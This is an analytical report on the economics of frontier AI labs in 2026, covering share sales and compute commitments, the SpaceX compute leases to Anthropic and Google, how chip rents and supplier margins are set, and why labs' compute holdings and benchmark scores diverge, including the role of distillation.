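In October, Tully expected Anthropic's stock market listing to raise about another $100 billion. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. AI shares fell that autumn, which may or may not explain the smaller target. A sale that raised $60 billion would pay for about six quarters of compute at the latest rate of spending. Together with the $122 billion, it would cover about a fifth of the company's $895.4 billion of commitments.

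OpenAI depends on investors even more. It loses about $44 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. In October, it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. An error of that size matters more to OpenAI than to a company that funds itself, because OpenAI's compute budget depends on what investors believe about its future sales.

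The owners of data centres face the same problem on a larger scale. Patel's firm estimates that capital expenditure on AI will total about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. Companies can pay for about $6 trillion from their own cash, so lenders have to supply the other $5 trillion. At a rate of 8%, which Patel thinks Meta would happily pay, the interest would be $400 billion a year, nearly four times what the two labs now earn.

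This much borrowing could raise interest rates for all borrowers. Patel expects governments, banks and home buyers to compete with data centres for the same money. Higher rates would make borrowing more expensive for the labs. They also reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away, which lowers share prices, including those of AI companies, and makes it harder to raise money by selling shares.

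Chip suppliers can fill part of the gap. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the chip designer Broadcom could provide Anthropic with $42 billion of financing, Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion. This would help Anthropic equip its own data centres sooner, but Anthropic would have to repay the money out of later revenue.

### Opposition and delayed releases

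Even a well-funded lab needs a place to put its chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in a year, so the direct effect has been modest.

Local opposition to data centres may grow. Patel points to a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt to make data centres pay their neighbours' property taxes in Ohio, where OpenAI wants to build its ten-gigawatt site. After the November elections, a Futurism headline described an "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres from voters and said that OpenAI vowed to build more of them. Local restrictions can weaken the revenue loop without stopping construction altogether, since anything that raises the price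 of a megawatt reduces how many a lab can buy.

Delays in releasing models reduce the revenue available to buy compute. In August, Patel complained that OpenAI was holding back Astra and had stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic had not released its next Mythos model. OpenAI has since released Astra, but even a short delay is expensive. If a delay had kept Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at its second-quarter level, the company would have earned $5.4 billion less, over half of its compute bill.

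Success at automating research could cause further delays. In its November filing, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" reach its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching it would bring extra safety rules. If those rules slowed releases, progress in automating research would reduce the revenue available to buy compute.

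The effect on competition depends on what the rules cover. If a lab can't sell a new model for six months but can use it for research, it loses revenue but keeps its automated researchers. A lab with large cash reserves would cope best with that loss. Dwarkesh Patel worries that the lab could make years of progress while the public had only older models. If the rules also restrict internal use, as Dylan Patel expects governments to do, both loops slow down, and a rival outside those rules could catch up.

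### Buying too much

Labs sign contracts for compute before they know how much revenue they will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was wary of this in late 2025. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." His reason was that revenue adds to a company's profits and a data centre subtracts from them.

Anthropic has since taken on far larger obligations. Its October filing listed $417 billion of compute deals that start in 2026 or 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion more that start between 2028 and 2031. One group of deals gives it access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and says that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it. By contrast, Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*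 that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use and can leave at any time.

Suppose a lab earns $68 billion a year and spends $40 billion on compute, about Anthropic's third-quarter rate. It expects revenue to triple, so it signs contracts that triple its compute bill to $120 billion. If it is right, it has $84 billion left for other costs. If revenue grows by only half, to $102 billion, it can't pay for the compute. Cancelling 30% of the contracts would cut the bill to $84 billion and leave $18 billion. Anthropic's other costs already run at about $22 billion a year without the donation charges, so a lab like it would still lose money despite 50% revenue growth.

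Buying too little compute is also costly, as Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute shows, but it only reduces a lab's profits for a while, whereas buying too much can bankrupt the lab. A lab that overbought could use the spare chips for research, and if the software loop was strong, the results might eventually rescue it. Until then it would still owe rent every month, and it would probably be asking investors for the money just after missing its forecast.

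## Who keeps the money

Even a lab that buys the right amount of compute may keep only a small part of the value its research creates. The company renting chips to the lab can charge more as the lab's models improve, and the lab's customers may gain far more from those models than they pay.

### How the price of compute forms

Suppose two labs each want one more gigawatt. One would earn $50 million a year from each megawatt, and the other $45 million. Smaller companies that serve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can pay up to $20 million a year per megawatt and would rent any amount at that price. If data centre owners have three gigawatts to rent, they have to rent the last one to the smaller companies at $20 million per megawatt, so neither lab needs to pay much more than that. If the owners have only one gigawatt, the labs bid against each other until the price reaches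 $45 million and the second lab drops out.

In 2026, compute owners still need customers other than Anthropic and OpenAI for most of the compute they add. That would change if the two labs wanted 70% of new compute in 2028. Patel thinks the labs would then have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt, compared with the usual $10 million to $15 million.

Prices have moved only slightly in that direction. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% during the year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a megawatt that used to cost $12.5 million would now cost about $16 million, which closes a tenth of the gap to the $50 million that Anthropic can earn from it.

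Long contracts explain much of the delay. Most cloud companies sign up a customer before they build, so they agree on a price while the customer can still go elsewhere, and that price holds for years. If a lab rents 80% of its compute at an old price of $12.5 million and the rest at $25 million, it pays an average of $15 million even though the market price has doubled. Anthropic has benefited from such contracts. Its compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance.

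For the same reason, Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. The exceptions are companies, mainly SpaceX in 2026, that build without a customer and have working chips to offer when a lab runs short.

### The Colossus lease

SpaceX trains its Grok models mostly at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the deal's growth through the two companies' announcements and filings. The September figure comes from a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

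| 2026 | Size | Monthly rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | over 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| June | about 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion | $44–46 billion |
| September | not disclosed | not disclosed | up to $84.5 billion |
| October | not disclosed | about $3.1 billion from December | up to $120.5 billion |

The June rent comes to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. If every chip used as much power as those at Colossus 1, the 325,000 chips would need about 440 megawatts, and Anthropic would be paying $34 million a year per megawatt. Patel's figure for this deal seems to be $25 million, which would be right if the chips at Colossus 2 use more power. Either way, Anthropic was paying at least twice the middle of the usual range. The October rent is two and a half times as high, but we can't tell whether the price per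 chip also rose without knowing the number of chips.

In return, Anthropic got working chips within weeks. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts list an unnamed Customer B that paid it about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX. According to the figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic's compute costs rose that quarter by about 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The lease could still be a good deal, because Anthropic may have used many of the chips for research that will pay off later.

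SpaceX gained more immediately. Its AI division, which also includes Grok and the social network X, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter, when the lease was just starting, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the third quarter, the division's revenue almost tripled to $7.56 billion. If all of Customer B's payments went to that division, they made up two thirds of its revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX as a whole went from an operating loss of $143 million to an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

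SpaceX may also have given up little by renting out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in passing data between Colossus 1 and its other sites. Those problems matter most for a training run spread over several sites, but a lab can serve customers from one site without fast links to the others. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

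Patel suggests that SpaceX will recover everything it spent on this compute within a year, which looks optimistic. OpenAI's plan for Ohio implies a cost of up to $50 million a megawatt. At that cost, even before paying for electricity, an owner would need two years to get its money back at an annual rent of $25 million a megawatt, or 15 months at $40 million.

### How long the high rent can last

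SpaceX can't count on its two agreements with Anthropic lasting two years. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that his company asked for the short term. A short term makes sense for an owner that expects to charge more later, but it also lets Anthropic leave when it finds something cheaper. Anthropic says in its filing that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX lease first.

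The cheaper compute may arrive late, though. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cancellable or depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can borrow enough to build. Nearly all of this is due after September 2027. Musk claims that lenders have almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres. He benefits if customers believe this, but if it is true, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

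SpaceX expects high prices to continue. It forecasts revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it has ten gigawatts running. If that is a yearly figure, it implies $30 million to $50 million a megawatt, whereas Patel thinks most compute will stay under $20 million. In November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another ten gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth 2026, *Musk*). At $25 million a megawatt, this would cost $250 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could afford that much only if its revenue kept growing very fast or the price came down.

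### The sale to Google

SpaceX signed a similar deal with Google in June. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) puts the price at US$920 million a month, or about US$30 billion in all (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The agreement covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Google could have cancelled if SpaceX had missed a deadline at the end of September, but Gerut lists Google among the companies leasing SpaceX's compute in October.

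Google is paying about $8,400 a month for each chip, more than twice the $3,800 that Anthropic paid in June. The chips in Google's deal may be much better, so the price gap for the same amount of computation is probably smaller. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel priced this deal at $40 million a megawatt. Google is paying this even though it owns more AI compute than any other company and designs its own chips. A spokesperson said the deal would help Google Cloud meet demand.

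At these prices, the owner of the chips takes a large share of what a lab can earn with them. The table is based on the assumptions that a lab earns $50 million a year by serving customers with a megawatt of chips, and that the owner's costs are $12.5 million.

| Yearly rent | Left for the lab | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | $37.5 million | none |
| $25 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
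| $40 million | $10 million | $27.5 million |

### Chip and memory makers

An owner's costs soon rise above $12.5 million once its suppliers see what it charges. Patel expects Nvidia to see reason to raise its own prices, and the companies that make memory for Nvidia's chips to do the same. He says memory makers have raised prices quickly, while TSMC has raised them very slowly.

The best evidence is for memory. Contract prices for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, rose by more than 50% in a single quarter in early 2026, according to *递归算力资本周期* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It attributes the rise to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. In 2023, by Patel's account, memory makers made no money from AI memory, however much it was worth to the buyers. He thinks they now keep a much larger share of the gains than TSMC does.

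Nvidia raised the prices of its chips for businesses by about 15% in August 2026. The increase would take little from a lab that earns $50 million from a megawatt. OpenAI's Georgia site will cost about $9 million a megawatt before chips, which suggests that chips and other equipment account for roughly $40 million of the $50 million a megawatt in the Ohio plan. A 15% increase on all of that equipment would add $6 million, or $1.2 million a year if the chips last five years. But Nvidia was already very profitable. Patel says that until about a year ago, chip suppliers were making all the profit in AI.

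The suppliers could charge much more. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of spending on a chip factory lets it make enough chips for one new gigawatt every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the first year's chips earn $500 billion over five years, the second year's earn $400 billion in the remaining four, and so on, for a five-year total of $1.5 trillion. The assumed $100 billion is twice what Anthropic now earns per gigawatt, and much of the money has to pay for data centres, power and research. If half of it went on those costs, the remainder would still be over 100 times the $6 billion spent on the factory.

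Some suppliers sell for less than buyers would pay. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dylan Patel advises anyone who can get ASML to sell them one for $400 million to hold it and resell it later for more than $1 billion. ASML could presumably take more of that difference by raising its price.

### What customers gain

Customers may still gain more than all the companies that supply them. Patel thinks so, and says that Jane Street, the trading firm, makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns by selling them. His other example is Meta, which he says was at one point rumoured to account for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. A small improvement in how Meta chooses advertisements can be worth a great deal when it applies to billions of dollars of sales. Patel gives no figures for either company's gain, so this is an informed impression.

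Falling prices support his view. The Huxiu article cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of running a model of a given ability falls about 50-fold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, 80% below the previous version. A company that needs the same work done every year keeps almost the whole saving. But most companies move to better models and give them longer tasks, and the average company's AI budget rose from $1.2 million in 2024 to $7 million in 2026.

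Competition among AI workers could also pass the gains on to customers. Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of a million office workers, who would earn $100 billion a year at $100,000 each. But Dylan Patel pointed out that a million extra software engineers would lower the price of software engineering. A lab might then earn much less than $100 billion from the gigawatt, and the companies that buy software would keep the difference.

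### Cheap models as a limit on prices

Open-weight models set the most direct limit on what a lab can charge. Anyone can use such a model without paying its developer, so the companies that host it compete until its price is close to the cost of the compute. Suppose a host charges $1 for a task and the customer then spends $3 correcting the result. A frontier lab whose model needs no corrections can charge up to $4. If the next open-weight model cuts the corrections to $1, the lab's limit falls to $2, even if its own model is no worse than before.

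Expensive compute weakens this limit. If the rent on a megawatt doubles from $12.5 million to $25 million, a host with no other large costs has to roughly double its price. The labs' demand for chips raises rents and so makes their cheapest competitors more expensive, which lets the labs charge more too. Hosts with old contracts or their own chips can delay raising prices for a while.

Holding back the best models would have the opposite effect. Suppose a lab earns $50 million a megawatt from its best model, but only $25 million from an older one that open-weight models have nearly matched. If it may sell only the older model, it can no longer pay $40 million a megawatt for chips to serve customers. Rents would fall, SpaceX and other owners would lose some of their profit, and hosts of open-weight models could afford more chips.

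Rents might not fall if the lab could still use its best model for research and valued that research enough to keep bidding. Even this was doubtful at OpenAI in August 2026 because, according to Patel, few people inside the company were using Astra.

### Who pays for the next round of research

The rent a lab pays for chips may fund a competitor's research instead of the lab's own experiments and automated researchers. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter, nearly four times what Customer B paid it. Analysts expect that spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. If SpaceX rents out enough of the new chips, the extra supply will push rents down, and the labs will keep more of their revenue.

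Unless chip and memory makers use some of the money they receive to finance the labs, that money takes longer to help anyone's research, because new factories take years to build.

If owners and suppliers build too much, customers will keep more of the money. The Huxiu article compares this with the telecoms boom, when companies spent over $500 billion on fibre-optic cable in the five years after 1996. When the boom ended, 85–95% of the fibre lay unused and WorldCom, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt. YouTube and Netflix later built their businesses on the cheap bandwidth. A glut of AI chips could similarly ruin heavily indebted owners while making experiments cheap for any lab that still had money. Labs with long contracts at the old prices would benefit least.

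Most of the money that customers make by using AI does not fund AI research. Jane Street, for example, keeps its trading profits. Meta is different because it has its own frontier lab, so if Claude makes Meta's advertisements more profitable, Anthropic is helping to pay for a competitor's chips.

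## Companies whose compute and results do not match

In late 2026, labs with more chips generally have better models, but several labs do much better or worse than their chips would suggest. Meta, for example, has bought a lot of work from Claude, although at the end of 2025 its own lab had almost as much computing capacity as Anthropic. It would have had little reason to do that if compute alone decided who has the best models.

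### Chips and scores side by side

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest labs use, leaving out chips that their parent companies rent to others or use for advertising. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score for model quality, the Intelligence Index. It introduced the fifth version in October. The November scores come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

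| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 61 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | first, so above 62 |
| Meta | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 50 or less (October) |
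| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 50 or less (October) |

The last two scores, for Meta and SpaceXAI, are upper limits. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models and Google came next with a score of 50, so Meta and SpaceXAI can't have scored above 50.

The same three labs lead in chips and in scores, and only Anthropic's rank clearly differs between the two. This gives some support to the view that compute decides who gains, but with five labs, the same three would lead both rankings by chance one time in ten.

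The scores are almost a year newer than the chip estimates. This gap is less of a problem because a lab needs its chips months before it releases a model. In the Dwarkesh interview in August, Patel said the best model at the time came from a training run in February.

The order of the top three is not very stable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google took first place on October 28. By November 17 it was third. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and AI research, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first instead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

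### Anthropic

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The gap in spending was wider: Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, and OpenAI's was $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, accounted for about half of Anthropic's power.

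Anthropic succeeded partly because it devoted a larger share of its compute to research and development than OpenAI did. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on R&D, equivalent to some 870,000 H100s at the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half. If its share was 60%, it had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, or 82% of OpenAI's figure. Anthropic would then have trailed OpenAI by much less in research compute than in total compute.

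Anthropic's top scores also cost more to achieve. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 at an average of $10.04 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 a task and scored only 35. Prices include profit, so they are a poor measure of compute, but Anthropic's models may score a few points higher because they use more compute for each answer.

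Better algorithms or data could explain the rest. Anthropic also had the two best models in August, so its lead wasn't the luck of one release. It keeps its methods and training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether algorithms or data matter more.

Anthropic may soon stop being an exception. Patel expects it to finish 2026 with more than five gigawatts of compute, about the same as OpenAI.

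### Google

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but DeepMind uses only about half of Google's chips. That explains why DeepMind wasn't far ahead of every other lab, but not why it spent much of 2026 behind. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, but Google probably gets the same computation for less than half the price because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit. Based on this, Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had roughly a million H100-equivalents for research and development, slightly more than OpenAI.

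Even so, by the end of September Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). 龙's *RSI时代将至* reports that Google had rejected several candidates for a larger model because they did not improve enough on Flash. At the start of September, its next flagship, Gemini 4, was stuck in post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning.

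Google reacted mainly by changing its staff and organisation. It hired Barret Zoph, who had led post-training at OpenAI, and set up a coding team under DeepMind's chief technology officer, with co-founder Sergey Brin supervising directly. Gemini 4 Argon, released at the end of September, scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model of that class. Google released three more models within the next seven weeks.

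Methods and management therefore seem to have held Google back more than a lack of chips did. But the reorganisation can't explain all of Google's improvement, because Gemini 4 was already in post-training when 龙 described it.

### Meta and SpaceXAI

At the end of 2024, Meta's lab probably had slightly more compute than Anthropic. Meta's lab then quadrupled its chips in a year and still fell behind. Epoch AI's estimate already excludes the chips Meta uses to recommend posts and advertisements, so advertising can't be the direct reason. The estimate is rough, but even at the bottom of its range, Meta's lab had half as many chips as Anthropic.

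Meta doesn't seem to have used its chips well. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

Meta's managers apparently thought they lacked the right people, though they may have been wrong. In 2025 they recruited top researchers with enormous pay packages and spent $15 billion to bring in the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The results have been mixed. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the nine tests in the index, but Meta was still at least eight points behind the leader overall.

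SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is less of an exception than the size of its Colossus data centres suggests. At the end of 2025 it had the fewest chips of the five labs, just over a third of OpenAI's number, so we would expect its models to be weaker. But it does seem to have wasted some compute. Epoch AI wrote in April that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the size of their training runs.

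By August, however, Grok 4.6 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 scored 23 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). SpaceXAI's compute had also grown. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, even after SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

SpaceXAI made Grok 4.7 larger than Grok 4.6 and trained it longer with reinforcement learning. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks that take hours at a computer's command line, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. The company also chose harder training tasks, so compute isn't the only possible cause of the improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% on the same test.

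### Labs with a tenth of the chips

The biggest mismatch is in China. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have 200 megawatts or less. If their chips were as efficient as those OpenAI rents, that would power at most about 190,000 H100-equivalents, a ninth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46 in October, when the best model scored 58. Meta's lab had around five times as many chips and scored at most four points more.

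How close Moonshot is to the leader depends on the test. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was three points on the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index and is 12 on the new one. The company now bases 60% of the index on tests with secret questions or answers, so a lab gains less by tuning its model to well-known tests. That would explain the wider gap if Chinese labs had done more such tuning than others.

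But some of the change may come from the choice of tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index but is seven points behind it on the new one, even though Google has plenty of chips.

The scores also vary a lot between tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A lab needs models that are good at research to automate its own work, so Moonshot may be further behind in the ability that matters most for this.

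Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis tested it. The best models with released weights, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

### Three ways to save compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked how a lab could compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. The lab could invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each option closes the gap only if it helps the small lab more than the large ones, because a threefold efficiency gain for every lab would leave the gap at tenfold.

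**Inventing.** A shortage of chips can push a lab to take risks on methods that save compute. DeepSeek, for example, developed less compute-intensive forms of attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another) and reinforcement learning. But large labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, both came from large labs. Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect invention to close any of the gap between large and small labs, and thinks it might widen it. Methods that bring larger gains at larger scale would widen it further.

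Knowing that something works makes it much easier to copy. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had several imitators within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

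However, a lab that copies another still needs a new training run, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Large labs can also copy small ones, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI doesn't quantify the effect of replication but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold gap.

**Training on a rival's outputs.** A lab has a leading model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method often called distillation. This is the only one of the three for which Epoch AI estimates a saving. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, and the smaller models learned a large part of what R1 could do.

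| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that it reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times for GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more for an easier mathematics test. In a broader comparison, Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because distillation was only one of several improvements. Its overall guess, which it calls weak,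 is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" but doesn't close it.

If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of four, it shrinks a tenfold compute gap to 2.5-fold. A lab with 200 megawatts would still be about sixfold behind a rival with five gigawatts. That could explain why Chinese labs are close to the frontier without leading it.

Distillation seems to be the best single explanation for how they stay so close, but it can't be the only one. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on the rest of their research as on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything. A lab also has to build its own system for reinforcement learning, because a model learns some kinds of reasoning only by trial and error. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular tests than in general use, which fits the larger gap on the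 new index.

### A lab with research and no product

Safe Superintelligence has no public model to rank. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 and declared safe superintelligence its only goal and product. According to 龙, the company announced in 2026 that it would expand its compute tenfold over the next 12 months, explaining that "our research is worth scaling," and Nvidia announced a large investment in it at about the same time.

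The announcement partly supports both the algorithm view and the compute view. Good ideas, or at least the promise of them, attracted the money for chips. But the lab most committed to research also decided it needed far more chips to use its ideas.

Even a tenfold expansion may leave it well behind. If it started with 50 megawatts, for example, it would reach 500, a tenth of what Patel expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Until it releases a model or publishes results, outsiders cannot tell whether its research makes up for having less compute.

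### When AI does most of the research

People did most of the research behind these results. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August 2026, and a much smaller share at the start of the year. These cases are therefore a poor guide to mostly automated research, especially where the explanation depends on talent or management.

Meta's problem might become easier to solve if its weakness is a shortage of good researchers and the leading labs sell AI that can do the same work. Meta could then rent that AI and use it alongside its own chips. Labs would differ less in talent, and their ranking would depend more on compute. But if the leaders keep their best automated researchers to themselves, Meta would have to use weaker ones to catch up, and hiring a few famous people would no longer help much.

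Withholding models would hurt Chinese labs more, because they would have no outputs to train on. Copying methods would also become less effective unless automation sped up copying too, because a delay of a few months leaves a lab further behind when the leaders move faster. Epoch AI thinks automated research could widen the gap between large and small labs even if their shares of compute stayed the same, because the large labs can run more copies of the best models.

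The comparison of the five largest labs can't show how a much larger gap in compute would affect results. OpenAI had less than three times as many chips as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and good management or a better training method can plausibly offset a gap of that size. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding compute as fast as Patel expects, their rivals may face gaps several times as large.

Total compute may also become a worse measure of research compute. 龙 relays an example from the investor Gavin Baker, in which a lab with ten gigawatts uses eight for customers and two for training. After a breakthrough, the lab switches to two for customers and eight for training, which quadruples its training compute without any new chips. That change is bigger than the difference between OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

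So far, automation hasn't put the leaders out of reach of rivals with plenty of chips. Google and SpaceXAI each raised their scores by 23 points in 2026, on different versions of the index, while Anthropic was handing more and more of its research to Claude. Google and SpaceXAI presumably had automated researchers too. A stronger software loop could make such a recovery much harder.
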